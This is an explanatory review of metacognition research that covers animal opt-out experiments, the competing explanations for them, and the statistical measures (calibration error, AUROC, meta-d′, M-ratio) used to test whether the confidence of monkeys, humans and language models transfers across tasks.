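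The transfer to memory is the most impressive result, because the same four pictures appeared on every test and no screen looked harder than another. In the first session, the monkeys opted out much more after long delays. When they had to decide whether to opt out before seeing the test, they still opted out more as the delays got longer, although the difference between the longest and shortest delays was not quite significant. With only six monkeys, a real effect could easily fall short of significance.

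Brown thinks that a monkey may begin by relying on obvious features of the display. Each new task weakens the link between the button and any particular display, until the monkey relies on something common to all the tasks, perhaps uncertainty. On this account, practicing several tasks taught the monkeys to use a signal they may already have had. But the monkeys would have failed if they had been given only one attempt at transfer, and they had practiced opting out on three different tasks by the time they passed. Hampton (2019) summarizes the research as showing that monkeys generalize "at least weakly" to other domains.

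The evidence also comes from a narrow range of animals. All the studies of generalization across tasks and stimuli listed in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) used rhesus monkeys. Foote and Crystal (2007) found that rats opted out of hard judgments about the length of a noise, but did not test for transfer. Pigeons have not reliably passed even the basic opt-out test.

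### Explanations that survive a change of task

Hampton identifies a cue that the betting experiments did not remove. The monkeys answered more slowly when they were wrong, and they also placed smaller bets after slow answers. Slow answers go with errors in both perception and memory, so a monkey that had learned to bet low after a slow answer would have transferred the rule immediately. That would be weak domain generality. There is some evidence that monkeys don't depend on response time. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance*, monkeys' response times were associated with their wagers only when the researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex. But those monkeys were doing a different task, so the result doesn't show what Kornell's monkeys did.

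Brown's monkeys could also have relied on reward history. They had practiced each new task before the button appeared, and during that practice they earned rewards much less often on some displays than on others. A monkey could have remembered that displays with nearly identical shapes led to fewer rewards and chosen the sure pellet instead. In the memory tasks, it could have remembered the same about long delays.

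Crystal (2019) raises a more general worry in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*. He and Foote had planned to follow their rat experiment with a transfer test, but he came to think that models without metacognition made such a test less likely to show that animals have it. In one such model, published by Smith and three colleagues in 2008, each possible response has a strength, and the animal makes the strongest one. The strength of an answer falls as the stimulus gets further from the clearest example of it, while the opt-out response has a constant, modest strength.

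Suppose a rat has to call noises short or long, with the shortest at 0 on a scale and the longest at 10. The formula and numbers here are only for illustration:

strength of "short" = e^(−0.3d), where d is the distance from 0

The strength of "long" falls in the same way with distance from 10, and the strength of opting out is always 0.35. A noise that seems to be at 2 gives "short" a strength of 0.55, so the rat answers "short". A noise that seems to be at 5 gives both answers a strength of only 0.22, so the rat opts out.

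In the model, the rat is also more accurate when it can opt out. The same noise can seem longer on one trial than on another. Suppose a noise that is really at 4 seems to be at 6. If the rat has to answer, it says "long" and is wrong. If it can opt out, it presses the button, because the button's 0.35 is more than the 0.30 for "long". When the same noise seems to be at 3, the rat answers "short" and is right. The rat therefore avoids many of its errors without evaluating itself.

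According to Crystal, this model also predicts the results of Hampton's memory experiment, including the trials with no picture. A different model, which Le Pelley built from basic principles of associative learning, reproduces the main patterns from Couchman's experiment, even though the feedback in that experiment was delayed.

A transfer test doesn't obviously rule out the 2008 model. The strength of the opt-out button doesn't depend on the stimulus, so the button could work in any new task as soon as the animal has learned the answers. The model might even explain why Brown's monkeys opted out so much on the brightness task, if their new answers were still weaker than their old ones, but general uncertainty about a new task would also make them opt out more. It is also debatable how minimal the model is. Its answer strength is higher for right answers and controls whether the animal answers,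 which makes it close to an image classifier's confidence. If the model passes a transfer test, the test has therefore not solved the triviality problem.

Subias and colleagues report a consensus that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain what primates do in these experiments. They note that people use external cues when they judge themselves, so it may be unfair to dismiss an animal for doing the same. Crystal had already warned that asserting a consensus would not resolve the dispute. He wants researchers to build an explicit computational model of metacognition, compare it with the rival models, and look for results that only the metacognitive model can explain. When he wrote, nobody had specified such a model well enough to make the comparison.

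### Is the animal judging risk, difficulty or itself?

An animal may use a general signal of uncertainty without representing its own cognitive processes. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, hold that a process is metacognitive only if it represents another cognitive process, and that controlling one is not enough. They accept that monkeys make flexible decisions, but think that a monkey facing a hard trial imagines choosing either answer, expects a boring time-out, and finds the opt-out more attractive. On this view, the monkey is estimating the risk of what will happen if it answers.

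Capuchin monkeys had seemed unable to use the opt-out. The original task had two possible answers, so guessing earned a reward half the time. When researchers raised the number of answers to six, guesses succeeded less than 20% of the time, and capuchins began to opt out adaptively. This suggests that their earlier failure had more to do with tolerance for risk than with a lack of metacognition. The result doesn't show that macaques lack metacognition, because even a capuchin that knew its own accuracy very well would have less reason to opt out when guesses were often rewarded.

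The payoffs in Foote and Crystal's rat experiment fit the risk account quite well. A right answer earned six pellets, and declining earned three. Guessing between two levers would also have earned three on average, so the rats gained no extra food by declining hard trials. A dislike of gambling would explain why they declined them anyway.

Carruthers and Williams also cite an experiment in which Nicholson and colleagues gave people both an opt-out task modeled on the animal experiments and a task where they stated their confidence. If both tasks drew on the same self-monitoring, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other, but the correlation was nearly zero. Autistic adults did as well as others on the opt-out task but worse on the stated-confidence task. Carruthers and Williams admit that there could be two separate kinds of metacognition, but then the monkeys'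 ability would no longer look like a first step towards human self-awareness, which is a large part of why people care about that ability.

The risk account has to explain how the monkey estimates risk in a new task. If the estimate depends on how often similar trials were rewarded, it reflects the monkey's reward history. But if it depends on how strongly the present evidence favors an answer, the risk of a time-out is the probability that the answer is wrong. This is what the literature usually means by confidence, so the estimate could transfer to new tasks for the same reasons confidence could. Carruthers and Williams would still deny that the monkey represents this probability as a fact about its own mind.

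In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Peter Langland-Hassan discusses a related objection from Josef Perner. Langland-Hassan agrees that transfer shows an animal isn't just reacting to superficial features of the stimuli. But the animal may be judging that the trial is difficult, which would apply immediately to a new task and doesn't obviously require self-awareness. This judgment does depend on the animal's own abilities, but "This room is hot" also depends on the speaker's body, and nobody considers it a statement about the speaker's mind. Transfer can't distinguish "this trial is difficult" from "I am likely to be wrong", because both would carry over to the same new trials.

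Brown's data on the size task show how hard it is to tell the two judgments apart. Her monkeys were more accurate overall when they had a choice, but at any given difficulty they were no more accurate on trials they chose than on trials they had to take. They avoided the hard levels without showing that they could tell which individual trials they would get wrong. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on trials they chose even at the same long delay, which suggests that they were sensitive to what they remembered on each trial. Perner could reply that the test simply seemed harder to them when they had forgotten the picture.

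Langland-Hassan largely accepts the objection but argues that the experiments still matter. He starts from a theory on which people learn about their own minds by looking outward. To find out whether you believe that it is raining, you consider whether it is raining, and if you conclude that it is, you can safely say that you believe it. The theory does not explain how you learn that you have no opinion about the weather in San Francisco, because you cannot learn this from any fact about the weather there. Langland-Hassan suggests that a person can use difficulty to do so, by following the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer", as long as the difficulty is the difficulty that person has when trying to answer.

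Judging difficulty would then be part of full self-knowledge, unlike judging the temperature of a room. This is a good reason to study opt-outs. It also makes transfer important, because the rule would be of little use to someone who could detect difficulty in only one kind of question. But even if the reply is right, the monkeys have only the first half of the rule. The second half requires the concept of not knowing, and a monkey can press the opt-out button on any number of new tasks without it.

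## Measuring how good confidence is before and after a change of task

Brown's monkeys opted out far more often on their first new task, but that alone doesn't show that their confidence had become less informative. A tester needs a measure that isolates changes in how informative confidence is. The common measures respond to different things, and some change when the new task is merely harder or easier than the old one.

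### Calibration error

With the answers sorted into bins by confidence, the formula for expected calibration error (ECE) is:

ECE = Σ (n_j / n) × |conf_j − acc_j|

Here n_j is the number of answers in bin j, n is the total number of answers, and conf_j and acc_j are the bin's average confidence and accuracy. *How Reliable Are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* uses ten equal bins by default. If one bin holds 60 of 100 answers, with an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.75, and another holds the remaining 40, with an average confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.50, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

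ECE measures how closely a system's confidence matches its accuracy, so a system can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compares two imaginary models. One always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. The other is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is worse, at 0.16, but a user could identify every error from its confidence.

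Real models can also have well-calibrated confidence that barely separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answered questions about sounds, images and video, and then chose one of five levels of confidence. After a simple rescaling fitted on separate questions, these ratings had an ECE of 0.009 but an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance. The same kind of rescaling cut the ECE of every other method tested on Gemini from at least 0.25 to about 0.07 or less, so the large differences in ECE before rescaling came mostly from the scales of the raw scores.

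ECE is worth reporting when people will read the confidence as a probability, but a good ECE on a new task is weak evidence of transfer. If a model is overconfident on every task, a correction learned on one will help on most others. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that corrections transferred well between domains when confidence was off in the same direction in both. Corrections can also make calibration worse on a new task. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a correction fitted on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, improved calibration on a harder set called GSMHard, but one fitted on GSMHard generally worsened calibration on GSM8K. ECE also depends on how the confidence scores are binned, so the tester should use the same bins for both tasks.

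### AUROC

If C_right is the confidence in a randomly chosen right answer and C_wrong the confidence in a randomly chosen wrong one, the formula for AUROC gives half credit for ties:

AUROC = P(C_right > C_wrong) + ½ P(C_right = C_wrong)

Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have confidences of 0.7 and 0.6. Of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in four and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Psychologists often call this measure the type 2 AUROC, or AUC2, because it concerns judgments about one's own answers.

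AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a general tendency towards high or low confidence doesn't distort it, but a coarse scale can because it produces ties. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which over 75% of the confidences that models stated on a 0–100 scale fell on three values. A 0–20 scale gave consistently better results. A tester who changes the scale along with the task therefore can't tell which change affected the score.

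A respectable AUROC can also come from a small share of a model's answers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68 for small models that nearly always stated the highest possible confidence. The 3% to 13% of answers with lower ratings accounted for all of the AUROC above chance (0.5). A hospital that wanted to double-check the least certain fifth of such a model's answers could not identify them by their stated confidence, because too many answers share the top rating.

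AUROC is a good default for measuring transfer, because the criterion requires confidence to rank right answers above wrong ones. Its main weakness is that it also changes with performance on the first-order task, as *The future of metacognition research* points out. Correcting for this requires a separate measure of how well the system does the task.

### d′, meta-d′ and the M-ratio

That measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory. Imagine a system that has to say whether a sentence came from speech or writing. In the theory, each sentence gives the system one number, x, as evidence. The numbers for spoken sentences form a bell curve, the numbers for written sentences form another one lower down, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The system says "spoken" whenever x is above some cutoff. The distance between the centers of the two curves is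 d′, which a tester can estimate from the answers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of spoken sentences that the system calls spoken, the false-alarm rate is the share of written sentences that it calls spoken, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. A system that says "spoken" more readily might have 93% hits and 31% false alarms. It would get fewer sentences right (81% compared with 84%), but its d′ would still be about 2. So d′ separates ability from a preference for one answer, but it doesn't take confidence into account.

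If the system bases its confidence on how far x is from the cutoff, and loses no information in doing so, its AUROC will be about 0.80 when d′ is 2 and about 0.66 when d′ is 1. Its monitoring is equally good in both cases. When the task is harder, more of the errors come from evidence that lies well past the cutoff on the wrong side, so the system is confident in them. AUROC could therefore drop from 0.80 to 0.66 on a new task just because the new task is harder.

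Psychologists devised meta-d′ to deal with this. It is the d′ that a perfect monitor would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the tester observed. Software finds it by searching for the value that makes those ratings most likely. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A system with a d′ of 2 and an AUROC of 0.66 has a meta-d′ of about 1 if it favors neither answer, so its M-ratio is about 0.5. An M-ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the answers. The ratio can go above 1 if the system gets more evidence after it answers.

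Fleming notes that researchers have challenged the assumption that the M-ratio is fully independent of performance and bias. *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that performance affects the M-ratio weakly but strongly affects the difference meta-d′ − d′, which some researchers use instead. Because the M-ratio divides meta-d′ by d′, it is also unstable when the system is close to guessing. If d′ is 0.2, an error of 0.1 in meta-d′ changes the M-ratio by 0.5.

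Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on human data. To check that each one worked, he lowered a few confidence ratings by a point after right answers and raised a few by a point after wrong ones. All 17 scores fell. In one data set, altering 2% of the ratings took the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98. But many of the measures depended strongly on task performance, and he concluded that none was perfect. With 50 trials, altering 2% of the ratings moved the average measure by about a third of its normal fluctuation. With 400 trials, it moved the measure by about as much as its normal fluctuation. A test with 50 trials per task would therefore miss all but large losses. Whether a person gets the same score on a second occasion is a separate problem, which matters most when researchers compare people.

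### Using meta-d′ on AI systems

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue that researchers should use meta-d′ on AI systems whenever the task allows it. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks, each with two possible answers. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task.

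The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model used much, but not all, of the available evidence. Comparing models on the same task mostly led to the same conclusions with AUROC as with the M-ratio, but comparing one model across tasks did not. The AUROCs of GPT-5 and DeepSeek rose and fell with d′, while their M-ratios did not differ significantly between tasks. AUROC alone would have suggested that these models' confidence got worse on some tasks, when the difficulty of those tasks could explain the change.

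DeepSeek telling positive from negative sentences had a higher AUROC than Mistral telling speech from writing, but a lower M-ratio. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate the disagreement, and it differs in both model and task. It shows that the two measures can disagree when d′ differs a lot, which is likely in a transfer test, but not that they usually do.

Liu and colleagues cite an early version of Cacioli's paper as evidence that AUROC and the M-ratio rank a set of models in completely opposite orders, but Cacioli has since dropped the M-ratio from the paper. The models answered trivia questions in their own words, so there were no two alternatives from which to calculate d′. The early version used "right" and "wrong" as the alternatives instead. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence, so their ratio is close to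 1 whatever the model does. The measure that replaced the M-ratio ranks the four models in the same order as AUROC.

Cacioli also found that the automatic marker had rejected 53% of one model's answers that human judges accepted, and 26% of another's, mostly because the right answer was inside a longer sentence. After this was corrected, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four to the third most informative. Every measure of confidence depends on correct marking, and a new task often comes with a new marking scheme.

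### Measures based on information

Cacioli's replacement measure doesn't need a task with two alternatives. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the confidence removes:

normalized information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

If p is the system's accuracy, H(correct) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct before its confidence is known. I(correct; confidence) is the average reduction in that uncertainty once the confidence is known. The ratio I(correct; confidence) / H(correct) is 0 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if it fully determines whether the answer is correct. The four models Cacioli tested scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions.

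The measure suits open-ended questions and does not assume normal distributions. Small samples inflate it, so to correct for this Cacioli shuffles the confidences among the answers 2,000 times and subtracts the average score of the shuffled versions. Another drawback, which matters for transfer, is that a system that is reliably less confident when it is right would also score well, because its confidence still carries information. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* reports such a reversal on audio questions, where agreement between Gemini's repeated answers was associated with wrong answers. An AUROC below 0.5 would reveal the reversal, so testers should report AUROC alongside the information measure.

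### A system that knows only its average accuracy

All of these measures can mislead if the tester pools the results of two tasks. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 items right on task A and 30 of 100 right on task B. It reports a confidence of 0.9 on every A item and 0.3 on every B item. The ECE is then zero:

ECE = (100/200) × |0.9 − 0.9| + (100/200) × |0.3 − 0.3| = 0

Pooling the tasks gives 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs:

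| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Number of pairs | Which has higher confidence? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | The right answer | 6,300 |
| A | A | 90 × 10 = 900 | Tie | 450 |
| B | B | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | Tie | 1,050 |
| B | A | 30 × 10 = 300 | The wrong answer | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 7,800/9,600 = 0.81, which is better than the 0.78 that Steyvers and Peters report for GPT-3.5. Within each task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The system has learned two base rates, and its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones in either task. Its normalized information is zero within each task but 0.30 when pooled, about the same as the best of Cacioli's four models.

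Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give a formula that separates the two parts:

pooled AUROC = w × AUROC_within + (1 − w) × AUROC_cross

Here w is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same task. In the example it is 3,000/9,600, or 0.31. The AUROC for the remaining pairs is 6,300/6,600, or 0.95, which raises the pooled AUROC to 0.81. This effect depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the system got 80 items right on task B and reported 0.8 on each, its pooled AUROC would be only 0.60. Choosing a much harder second task therefore makes it easier for such a system to look good.

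The same problem arises in weather forecasting. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warned that scores pooled over places with different climates can misstate a forecaster's skill. Someone who always gives a 90% chance of rain in a wet town and 30% in a dry one will look skilled while ignoring the day's conditions.

Tasks should therefore have separate scores as well as a pooled one, because the difference can change which method looks best. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* compared two sources of confidence for a model called MiniCPM across four sets of questions. Asking the model how likely its answer was to be right gave a pooled AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.65 for a score based on the model's reasoning. When the researchers averaged the AUROCs of the four sets instead, both methods scored about 0.66, with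 the reasoning-based score very slightly ahead.

The pooled score is still useful because someone choosing between an A answer and a B answer should pick the A answer, and the system's confidence leads to that choice. Shea and Frith's common currency needs this kind of comparison between tasks. It also matters how the system arrived at 0.3 for task B. If it had seen marked B answers, it had only remembered a result. If it hadn't, it had correctly judged that the new task was hard for it, which is a limited form of transfer.

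### Difficulty within a single task

Scoring each task separately doesn't remove every effect of difficulty, because some questions within a task are harder than others. A system can get a good AUROC within task A by recognizing hard questions, without noticing anything about its own attempts at them. Langland-Hassan raised the same issue in discussing whether a monkey is judging the trial or itself. A tester can check for this in a language model by having it attempt each question several times and comparing its confidence in right and wrong attempts at the same question.

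Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this with records of AI agents that had tried the same programming jobs repeatedly. A predictor that used only each job's failure rate had a pooled AUROC of 0.945, but exactly 0.5 on attempts at the same job. A predictor given the first five turns of each attempt scored 0.69 when pooled, but only 0.54 on attempts at the same job. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found a similar gap in a reconstruction of a published probe. The probe seemed able to predict whether a model would solve a math problem from the model's internal activations after the first four tokens (words or pieces of words). Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but 0.496 on attempts at the same problem.

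Some confidence signals do better than chance on this stricter test. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a measure based on the gap between a model's scores for its top candidate words had an AUROC of 0.58 when comparing answers to the same question and 0.80 when comparing answers to different questions. About 99% of the right–wrong pairs came from different questions, so the pooled figure was also 0.80. For multi-step agents, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also compares attempts only at the same step, since an agent may become more confident just because it is nearly finished.

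The transfer criterion doesn't require a system to pass this stricter test. If a system is less confident on questions it tends to get wrong, its confidence is informative and a user can act on it. But an AUROC calculated across different questions isn't enough on its own to show that the system monitors its individual answers.

### A procedure for testing transfer

1. **Fix the confidence method on the first task.** This includes the confidence scale and the main measure. Write down how you will mark the answers to both tasks.
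2. **Freeze it and run the second task without feedback.** Report any results from rescaling separately.
3. **Check that there are enough errors.** *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 models on six groups of exam subjects, and half of the model–subject combinations had 20 errors or fewer. Each model's overall AUROC was fairly reproducible, but its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across subjects was not. With 20 errors among 200 answers, a measured AUROC of 0.70 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8.
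4. **Match the difficulty or model it.** For a task with two possible answers, compare M-ratios. Otherwise, choose questions so that accuracy is similar on both tasks, using results from an earlier run or from other systems. If you choose them by the outcomes you are about to score, you may select lucky guesses. Also keep the mix of easy and hard items similar, because Rahnev warns that mixing conditions can strongly affect the scores.
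5. **Compare the system with a baseline that knows only each task's average accuracy.** The baseline gives every answer in a task the same confidence, so its AUROC within a task is always 0.5, but its pooled score can be high. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), giving every item the average difficulty of its test produced a score of 0.81, though this couldn't put any two items from the same test in order.
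6. **Report accuracy, AUROC and ECE for each task and for both together**, with margins of error. Add the M-ratio where it applies.

The baseline is also useful for judging stated probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The system that reported 0.9 and 0.3 has a Brier score of 0.15. The baseline for step 5 reports the same numbers and so has the same score, which means the system does no better than that baseline. Its score is more than a third lower only when compared with the 0.24 it would get by always reporting its overall accuracy of 0.6.

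To pass, the system needs an AUROC on the second task alone that is above 0.5 by more than the margin of error. This AUROC doesn't have to match the one from the first task. If the AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.66 while d′ falls from 2 to 1, the confidence has carried over about as well as it could.

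## Comparing people's metacognitive ability across domains

Researchers often use the M-ratio to test whether people who monitor their own vision well also tend to monitor their memory well. Their results conflict, partly because each person's score is noisy.

### How the studies work

In a typical study, each person does two tasks, such as comparing two faint patterns and recognizing words from a list. After every answer they rate their confidence, often on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers calculate an M-ratio for each task, which measures how well the person's confidence reflects the evidence behind their answers. They then calculate the correlation between the two M-ratios across participants. A correlation (r) of 1 would mean that a person's score on one task perfectly predicts their score on the other, and an r of 0 would mean that it doesn't help at all. The square of r is the share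 of the variation that the two scores have in common, so an r of 0.5 means they share 25%.

Differences in skill can distort this comparison. Someone with sharp eyesight and a good memory would find both the perception task and the memory task easy, and measures such as AUROC are higher on easy tasks. Many experiments therefore adjust the difficulty for each person during the task. A common method makes the next trial harder after two right answers in a row and easier after an error, which keeps each person at about 71% correct.

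An early study, *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks* (Song, Kanai and colleagues, 2011), tested people on two visual tasks, one about contrast and one about orientation. People's ability to judge their own answers on one task correlated strongly with their ability to do so on the other. Their skill at the tasks themselves did not correlate, so the link couldn't have come from some people having better eyesight.

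### The gap between the senses and memory

Contrast and orientation are both visual, so that result is weak evidence about more distant domains. *Human Metacognition Across Domains* (Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues, 2018) combined 19 experiments from 12 papers. Nine of them compared perceptual tasks with each other, for example vision with hearing or touch, and their combined correlation was 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.76. The other ten compared perception with memory, and their combined correlation was only 0.09, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.21. The correlation across all 19 experiments was 0.27, which does not describe either group well.

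The results for perception were also mixed. *Behavioural, modeling, and electrophysiological evidence for domain-generality in human metacognition* reports that people's M-ratios correlated across hearing, touch, vision, and a combined sight-and-sound task. But in a study by Ais and colleagues that Rouault and colleagues review, people's AUROCs correlated between a hearing task and a brightness task but not between the other pairs of perceptual tasks. In another study, people's metacognition about their heartbeat correlated with their metacognition about their breathing, but neither correlated with metacognition about touch.

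The overall pattern is consistent with people having one system that monitors all the senses and a separate one that monitors memory, but Rouault and colleagues doubted that the experiments could support that conclusion. Many had few participants, and they used different measures of metacognition. Some compared a task that asked people to choose between two stimuli with one that asked a yes/no question about a single stimulus. Each of these problems could hide a real correlation between people's metacognitive abilities in perception and memory.

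### Noise can hide a real correlation

A person's M-ratio estimated from one session would differ somewhat if it were estimated from another set of trials. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Researchers mainly estimate it by comparing each person's scores on two halves of the trials (split-half reliability) or on different occasions (test-retest reliability).

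Rahnev found that all 17 measures he tested had very high split-half reliability, but that most had poor test-retest reliability. He reports that, in earlier work, Guggenmos (2021) found surprisingly low split-half reliability for the M-ratio, meta-d′, AUROC and the difference meta-d′ − d′, and Kopcanova and colleagues found low test-retest reliability for the M-ratio. The split-half results may conflict partly because reliability rises with the number of trials and falls when the people in the sample hardly differ, since most of the variation in their scores is then noise.

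Low reliability shrinks correlations by a predictable amount, which psychologists call attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability on task A × reliability on task B)

Suppose the true correlation between people's metacognitive ability in vision and in memory is 0.6, and each score has a reliability of 0.4. Researchers should then expect to observe a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.24. Even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.4.

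A smaller correlation takes many more people to detect. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of people needed is roughly:

n = (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

A study needs about 20 people to detect a correlation of 0.6 and about 134 to detect one of 0.24. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* reports that earlier studies of perception and memory had between 23 and 52 participants. If the observable correlation was 0.24, studies of that size would have missed it about 60% to 80% of the time.

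A result that isn't significant therefore shows little by itself, and the interval around it is more useful. Dividing by 0.4 reverses the attenuation in the example. This would raise Rouault and colleagues' correlation between perception and memory from 0.09 to 0.22 and the top of its interval to 0.53, so their result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

But reliabilities of 0.4 don't fit the results for perception. They would limit the expected correlation to 0.4, and the perceptual experiments averaged 0.55. Taken at face value, that average implies reliabilities of at least about 0.55. If the memory scores were equally reliable, the corrected correlation between perception and memory would be about 0.16, with an upper limit of 0.38. So noise alone doesn't easily explain the gap. Either the memory scores were noisier, or something inflated the perceptual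 correlations, or people monitor memory somewhat separately.

Even a precisely estimated correlation of zero wouldn't show that people use separate mechanisms for different domains, because the correlation could also be zero if each person used one mechanism for all domains and it worked equally well in everyone.

### Estimating everyone at once

Collecting hundreds of trials per task from each person makes the scores more reliable, but it is expensive and people get tired. Another approach is to account for the noise statistically. The usual method calculates an M-ratio for each person and treats it as exact. If Ben made only six errors in 40 trials, his confidence in those six answers largely determines his score, but the correlation gives his score the same weight as everyone else's.

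A hierarchical model estimates all the people and tasks together. It assumes that people's true M-ratios on the two tasks (M₁ and M₂) come from a two-dimensional bell curve:

(log M₁, log M₂) ~ Normal(averages, spreads, ρ)

Here the model estimates ρ, the correlation between the true values, directly from everyone's answers and ratings. Ben's uncertain score then has less influence, and the interval around ρ reflects that uncertainty. Rouault and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 simulated people and a true correlation of 0.5. The model's estimate was much more precise with 400 trials per person than with 50.

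*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* applied the method to 181 young adults in Grenoble, France. They did four tasks, each with 40 trials and two possible answers:

- **Word pairs:** after studying 40 pairs of words, they saw one word and chose which of two others went with it.
- **Dots:** they saw two circles for 0.7 seconds and chose the one with more dots.
- **General knowledge:** they answered questions on subjects such as art, sport and geography.
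- **Mental juggling:** they saw a string such as 7A5N2 for one second and chose the answer that combined its letters with the sum of its numbers, in this case 14AN.

After each answer they rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. The table shows how the results correlated across people.

| Pair of tasks | M-ratio, hierarchical model (95% interval) | M-ratio, calculated person by person | Average confidence |
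|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and dots | 0.28 (−0.03 to 0.60) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.41 (0.14 to 0.66) | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Word pairs and mental juggling | 0.44 (0.24 to 0.63) | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Dots and general knowledge | 0.69 (0.36 to 0.94) | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Dots and mental juggling | 0.65 (0.35 to 0.89) | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| General knowledge and mental juggling | 0.41 (0.16 to 0.65) | 0.12 | 0.37 |

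In the hierarchical model, five of the six intervals exclude zero. When the researchers calculated each person's M-ratio separately, only two correlations stayed significant after correction for the number of tests. The two columns don't necessarily conflict. For dots and general knowledge, the correlation is 0.69 in the hierarchical model and 0.21 with separate M-ratios. The attenuation formula predicts a drop of this size if both scores have a reliability of about 0.3, which is believable for 40 trials.

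The hierarchical estimates also have weaknesses. In the researchers' simulations, the model came closer to the true correlations than the usual method did with 40 trials per task, but not with 400. They generated the simulated data from the model itself, so this shows only that it works when its assumptions are correct. The main result also doesn't come from the analysis they preregistered. They had planned to use AUROC and switched to the hierarchical M-ratio after collecting the data, though they say this openly and give good reasons for it. Finally, the intervals are wide. A correlation between 0.36 and 0.94 means that people's metacognition on the two tasks shares anywhere from 13% to 88% of its variance.

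Performance doesn't explain the strongest correlation, because people who were good at the dots task were no better than others at general knowledge (r = −0.08). The researchers suggest the shared ability may be recognizing difficulty. Two circles with 50 and 52 dots are obviously hard to compare, and most people can tell that a question about an obscure painter is harder than one about a famous one. It is less obvious which word pairs will be hard to remember, which may be why the word-pair task correlated least with the dots task.

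As with the monkeys, people who do well on several tasks may then be good at spotting hard questions without noticing their individual mistakes.

### Two choices or a yes/no question

The format of the task can matter as much as its subject. Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, tried to explain why one earlier study had found a correlation between vision and memory and another had not. The first study used a forced choice between two stimuli for both tasks. The second used a forced choice for vision but a yes/no question for memory, such as whether a word was on the list.

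Three online experiments each tested 100 people, with 120 trials per task. All the tasks used clusters of circles. In the visual task, people judged the average size of the circles. In the memory task, they studied four clusters and later had to recognize them.

| Vision task | Memory task | People analyzed | Correlation of M-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | 96 | 0.31 |
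| Forced choice | Yes/no | 93 | 0.07 |
| Yes/no | Yes/no | 94 | 0.09 |

Only the first correlation was significant. Since the last experiment also used the same format for both tasks, Lee and colleagues argue that matching formats can't explain the correlation in the first experiment. They think yes/no questions make the correlation harder to detect. In a forced choice, people can compare two things directly, but a yes/no question requires comparing one thing with a standard in memory. A "no" answer may be especially hard to judge because it rests on the absence of evidence.

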